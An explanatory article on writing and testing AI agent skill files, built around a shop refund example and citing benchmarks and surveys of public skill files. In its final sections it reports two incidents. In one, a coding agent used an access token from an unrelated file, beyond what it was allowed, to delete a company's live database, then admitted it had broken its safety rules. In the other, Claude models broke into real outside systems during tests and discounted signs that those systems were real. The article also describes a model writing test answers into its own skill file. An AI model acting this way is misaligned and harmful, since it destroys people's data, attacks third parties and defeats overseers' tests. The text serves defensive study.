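Anthropic also tells authors to run representative tasks without a skill file first, record what goes wrong, build three tests from the failures, and then write just enough to pass them. The first runs are useful because they show what the agent does by default, but three random orders would rarely include one under fraud review. A file with just enough text to pass also relies on the model's defaults for everything else, and these may change with the next model.

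This is a good reason to test the file with every model that will use it, which is also part of the same advice. Anthropic warns that a file that works perfectly for Opus, its model for harder reasoning, may need more detail for Haiku, which is faster and cheaper.

The author should also watch which files Claude B opens. A skill can consist of several files, and Claude may read only the beginning of a file that another file refers to, so it can miss a rule that is in the text. In one of the guide's examples, Claude B writes a regional sales report and forgets to exclude test accounts, although the skill file mentions that rule. Claude A might suggest moving the rule or replacing "always" with "MUST". Adding more explanation would be the wrong fix because the rule was already in the file.

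The guide doesn't report how many gaps the procedure finds. If Claude A and Claude B are the same model, they may read a vague word the same way, and only the author can confirm whether that reading is the intended one.

### What a clean test requires

Even in a new session, Claude B may know more than what is in the file. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, which announces updates to a tool for writing skill files, warns that context can carry over from one test run to the next. The tool now runs each test with a separate agent that has a clean context. It can also have another agent compare results produced with and without the skill file, without telling that agent which are which.

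Instructions can leak test answers even when the agent using them starts with a clean context. In one experiment for *SkillsBench*, a model wrote skill files in one session and used them in a fresh one. On a task about the visual stability of a web app, Claude passed every time with its own skill file and never with the curated one. The session that wrote the file had worked in the test environment, and the file named the exact components at fault and listed every label that the checking program would look for.

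The manager could make the same mistake. If Claude A processes twelve orders with her and then writes the file, the file may include "order 8 is under review, so do not refund it". Claude B will handle order 8 correctly, then refund the next order under review.

| What can leak | How it could hide a gap in the refund file | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation or memory | Claude B still has the manager's explanation of the fraud rule | start a new session with memory off |
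| Notes and drafts | Claude B finds an older draft in its working folder | supply only the files the deployed agent will have |
| Test cases | the file contains answers for particular orders | test on orders the writing session never saw |
| Earlier runs | the database already shows which orders the last run refused | restore the database before each run |
| The tester's request | the manager writes "process this refund, but check for fraud" | word the request as the shop's system will |

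*SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence on skill files comes from agents that start fresh with a file chosen for the task. Deployed agents choose from whatever skills somebody has installed, and often carry memory from earlier work. The manager therefore needs a second test in the deployed setup, in addition to the clean one. If her agent succeeds only in the deployed setup, it is probably relying on something outside the file. If it succeeds only in the clean test, it may not be opening the file when deployed, or another skill may contradict the file.

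### Whether skill files help

If authors leave out what agents need, their skill files should make little difference. The first version of *SkillsBench* tested this on 86 tasks with seven combinations of model and harness. Curated files raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, while files the models wrote for themselves brought no benefit on average. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of that version, puts the effect of the models' own files at −1.3 points.

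The current version of *SkillsBench* has 87 tasks and 18 combinations. Curated files raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The researchers also tested model-written files in three of the combinations, and these made the results worse.

| Model and harness | No skill file | File written by the model | Curated file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
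| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

*Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the benchmark has since replaced some tasks and changed the instructions or environments of others, so results from different versions are not directly comparable. The change from no benefit to harm therefore doesn't show that newer models write worse files.

The content of the files was only part of the problem. The researchers read a sample of runs and found that in 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned the model's file. In Claude Code, the writing session sometimes used up effort the solver needed.

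One file that an agent did use presented an assumption as fact. The task was to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan, and the original version apparently left the unit of the coordinates open. The model's file stated as a "critical gotcha" that they were in millimetres, while the curated file warned against assuming this. Two solver runs applied the conversion without question, and their answers differed from the expected one by a factor of about a thousand. Ten days after the runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well.

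This experiment is harsher than Anthropic's procedure because the writing session had no input from an expert, only the task, the environment and what the model already knew. A manager who asks Claude to "write a refund skill" without working through any orders puts Claude in much the same position.

The curated files helped most when they supplied specialist knowledge. In one task, agents had to use US Geological Survey data to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill file, they tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With a file that gave the agency's standard distribution and the functions to call, they passed 68.5% of the time. A list based on a simple threshold might look plausible to someone who did not know the standard, so the missing standard was probably a silent gap.

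A file can help an agent without being sufficient. Agents with curated files still failed about half the time, even though those files averaged 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skill files in general. Longer files did not help more. Agents' scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks with the shortest files, but by only 0.7 on the five tasks with the longest. Five tasks are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that adding text may not close the remaining gaps.

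### The same file with different followers

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) examined how much the benefit of a skill file depends on the agent following it, by running the 87 tasks with three models in three harnesses. The curated files raised the overall pass rate in all nine combinations, by between 4.60 and 19.54 points. However, on 32 tasks (36.78%), the same files helped in some combinations and hurt in others.

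Some of those reversals are probably due to chance, because each task's figure comes from only three runs. If a file made no difference and every run had a 50% chance of passing, three runs with the file and three without would produce different pass counts 69% of the time. Pass counts would differ much less often on tasks that agents nearly always pass or nearly always fail.

The logs show a plausible cause for at least one reversal. The task was to schedule exams, and its skill files recommended integer programming, a demanding mathematical method. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the files, but with them it tried integer programming and ran out of time in all three. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same files and harness. In one of those runs, the system stopped its solver, so GPT-5.5 switched to a simpler method that the task also allowed. The same instructions were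 good enough for an agent that could recover from a failed method, but they made another agent perform worse.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for gaps by comparing the text of a skill file with the job. They had a model break each task into small operations and score how well a file supported each one: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for none and −1 for a conflict with the task. The file's score is the average:

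(full + 0.5 × partial − conflicting) / all operations.

Suppose a refund requires four operations: checking the delivery date, calculating the amount, checking for a fraud review and paying. If a file fully supports the calculation and the payment, gives a vague rule for lateness and omits fraud reviews, it scores (2 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.625. The zero for fraud reviews shows the gap, but only if somebody has already included that check in the list of operations.

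For 23 tasks, the researchers used these scores to choose among five published skill files. The files they chose passed 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points more often than the files that had ranked first for relevance. They ran each task three times, so the gain is only three or four more successes out of 69 in each combination. They also designed the method after studying these same tasks, so the gain might not carry over to new ones.

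### Surveys of public skill files

Running agents is expensive, so surveys of skill files usually examine only the text. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied 31 automatic checks to 138,133 public files from 20,556 code repositories. The checks detected at least one defect in 91.8% of the files, and the average file had 2.5 defects.

Many of these defects are packaging problems. The most common was a description that gave no guidance on when to use the skill (52.3% of files), which can stop an agent from choosing it. The next most common was a heading that repeated the skill's name (44.3%), which wastes a few words. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading their result as "92% of skills are broken".

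The checks most relevant to gaps test for reliance on the author's own setup. A file fails them if it names a particular AI model, uses a folder path or tool that exists on only one platform, or calls a command that works on only one operating system, such as `pbcopy`, which copies text to the clipboard on a Mac. About 5.8% of the files, or 8,000, had such a defect. The share was 12.8% among files marked as AI-generated and 4.6% among the rest, though the marked files may not be typical of what models write. A separate check tests for paths containing a user's own folder.

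Zhang and colleagues suggest that many authors solve a problem in conversation with a model, then save the result as a skill file. This would explain why local paths, model names and setup notes often appear together. They did not test this explanation, but it matches the web app task, where details of one session ended up in a file meant for general use.

The 5.8% is a poor estimate of how many files depend on their authors' surroundings. Pattern-matching can find a path such as `/Users/maria/orders.csv`, but it misses an instruction like "Check the delivery date and refund late orders", which works only if the database records a promised date and the follower knows the three-day rule. It also raises false alarms, such as flagging `pbcopy` in a file written only for Macs, where the command is appropriate.

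Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, examined fewer files but also looked for missing content. They collected 26 recommendations from 29 online guides, treated each violation as a fault, and checked 238 skill files from popular repositories. A language model made most of the judgements. The average file had 10.5 faults, and only one file had none.

Several common faults could leave an agent guessing. The agent had no way to ask a person for feedback in 77% of files and no step for checking its work in 69%, and 71% of files omitted common problems and their solutions. But the researchers didn't test whether fixing any of these faults would improve results, and some tasks, such as formatting dates, don't require feedback from a person.

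The detector and human reviewers also produced different rates for some faults. Reviewers found that 57% of the 53 files they labelled lacked an output template, whereas the detector flagged this fault in 25% of all 238 files. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, tried to predict from the text alone whether a skill file would help. They weakened good files one property at a time, such as how clearly a file defines inputs and outputs, and used the pairs of original and weakened files to build a score for each property from a model's internal representations. The scores for five properties correlated with gains on *SkillsBench* at 0.78 to 0.79. Part of that correlation may reflect differences in general quality, because the comparison included both weak and good files. The near-identical figures also suggest that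 the five scores overlap heavily.

### What later users change

Other people's changes to a published file can reveal knowledge that its author left out. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,126 modified copies of skills from six popular repositories. Users had added steps to a procedure in 17.8% of the copies, rules for deciding between courses of action in 15.1%, and firm requirements or prohibitions in 14.6%. Another 11.5% had been adapted to a different agent or tool.

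Each change shows where somebody wanted something the original did not provide, but not every change fills a gap in the instructions. Users translated the text in 11.5% of copies and weakened or removed a constraint in 9.2%. These users may have wanted different behaviour than the author did, and she may have written exactly what she intended. One repository supplied 61.6% of the copies, so the percentages may mostly reflect its skills.

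Most people who copy a skill file seem to leave it unchanged. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, matched 3,709 skill files in software projects to published originals. About 70% were nearly identical to the original, and users never modified 53% after adopting them. Users who customised a file mainly adapted it to their own environment. The unmodified files may have been sufficient, but their users may also have abandoned them or failed to notice a gap.

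If another branch of the shop adopts her refund file, the manager can collect the same kind of evidence on a small scale by asking to see every line its staff add. A new line such as "check the fraud team's spreadsheet first" would show her what she had assumed readers already knew.

### The PocketOS database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to a public account by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was using a Claude model in the programming tool Cursor and doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When its credentials didn't work, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which destroyed the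 live data and the backups Railway kept on the same volume.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its safety rules. Agents in the experiments by Ji and colleagues made similar guesses, often acting on a plausible but wrong object. But this agent already had rules against such actions, so a gap in its instructions was not the only cause.

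A fresh reader would probably not have caught the problem by reading the instructions. Such a reader can reveal that an author has left out something she knows, but Crane's team, which had created the token to manage web domains, did not know that it could also delete volumes. A careful reader might still have asked which credentials the agent could use, which could have led somebody to check the token.

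Running a fresh agent on the task would have revealed the danger only if its credentials had failed during the test and it had responded in the same way. The test would also have needed a disposable copy of the whole system, including a token with the same permissions, because otherwise the test itself could have deleted the data. If the agent chose deletion in only one run in a hundred, a few trial runs would probably have shown nothing wrong. Limiting what the token could do and keeping backups elsewhere would have been more reliable, because a wrong guess could not then have destroyed the data.

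### A simulation that was real

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

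The instructions contained a false statement, "You are in a simulation." It was clear and complete, so several fresh readers would all have understood it the same way. Asking the author would not have helped either, if the people running the tests also believed it. Giving the text to a fresh model in the same environment would have been unsafe, because that model could also have attacked real systems.

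Before any model started, a program could have caught the error by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine and stopping the test if the connection succeeded. This would check the statement against the environment, which nobody can do by reading the text alone.

A reader could still have helped by asking what the agent should do if each factual statement was false. The answer might have been a rule to stop and report if there was any sign that a system was real. The models might not always have obeyed this rule, since Anthropic concluded that they had discounted such signs, but it would have given them a definite alternative to continuing.

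The manager's test relies on a similar statement. She tells her agent that it is using a practice payment tool, but if somebody has connected that tool to the shop's bank account, every test refund will pay out real money. Before the first run, she should send a one-cent refund to her own account and check that it does not arrive.
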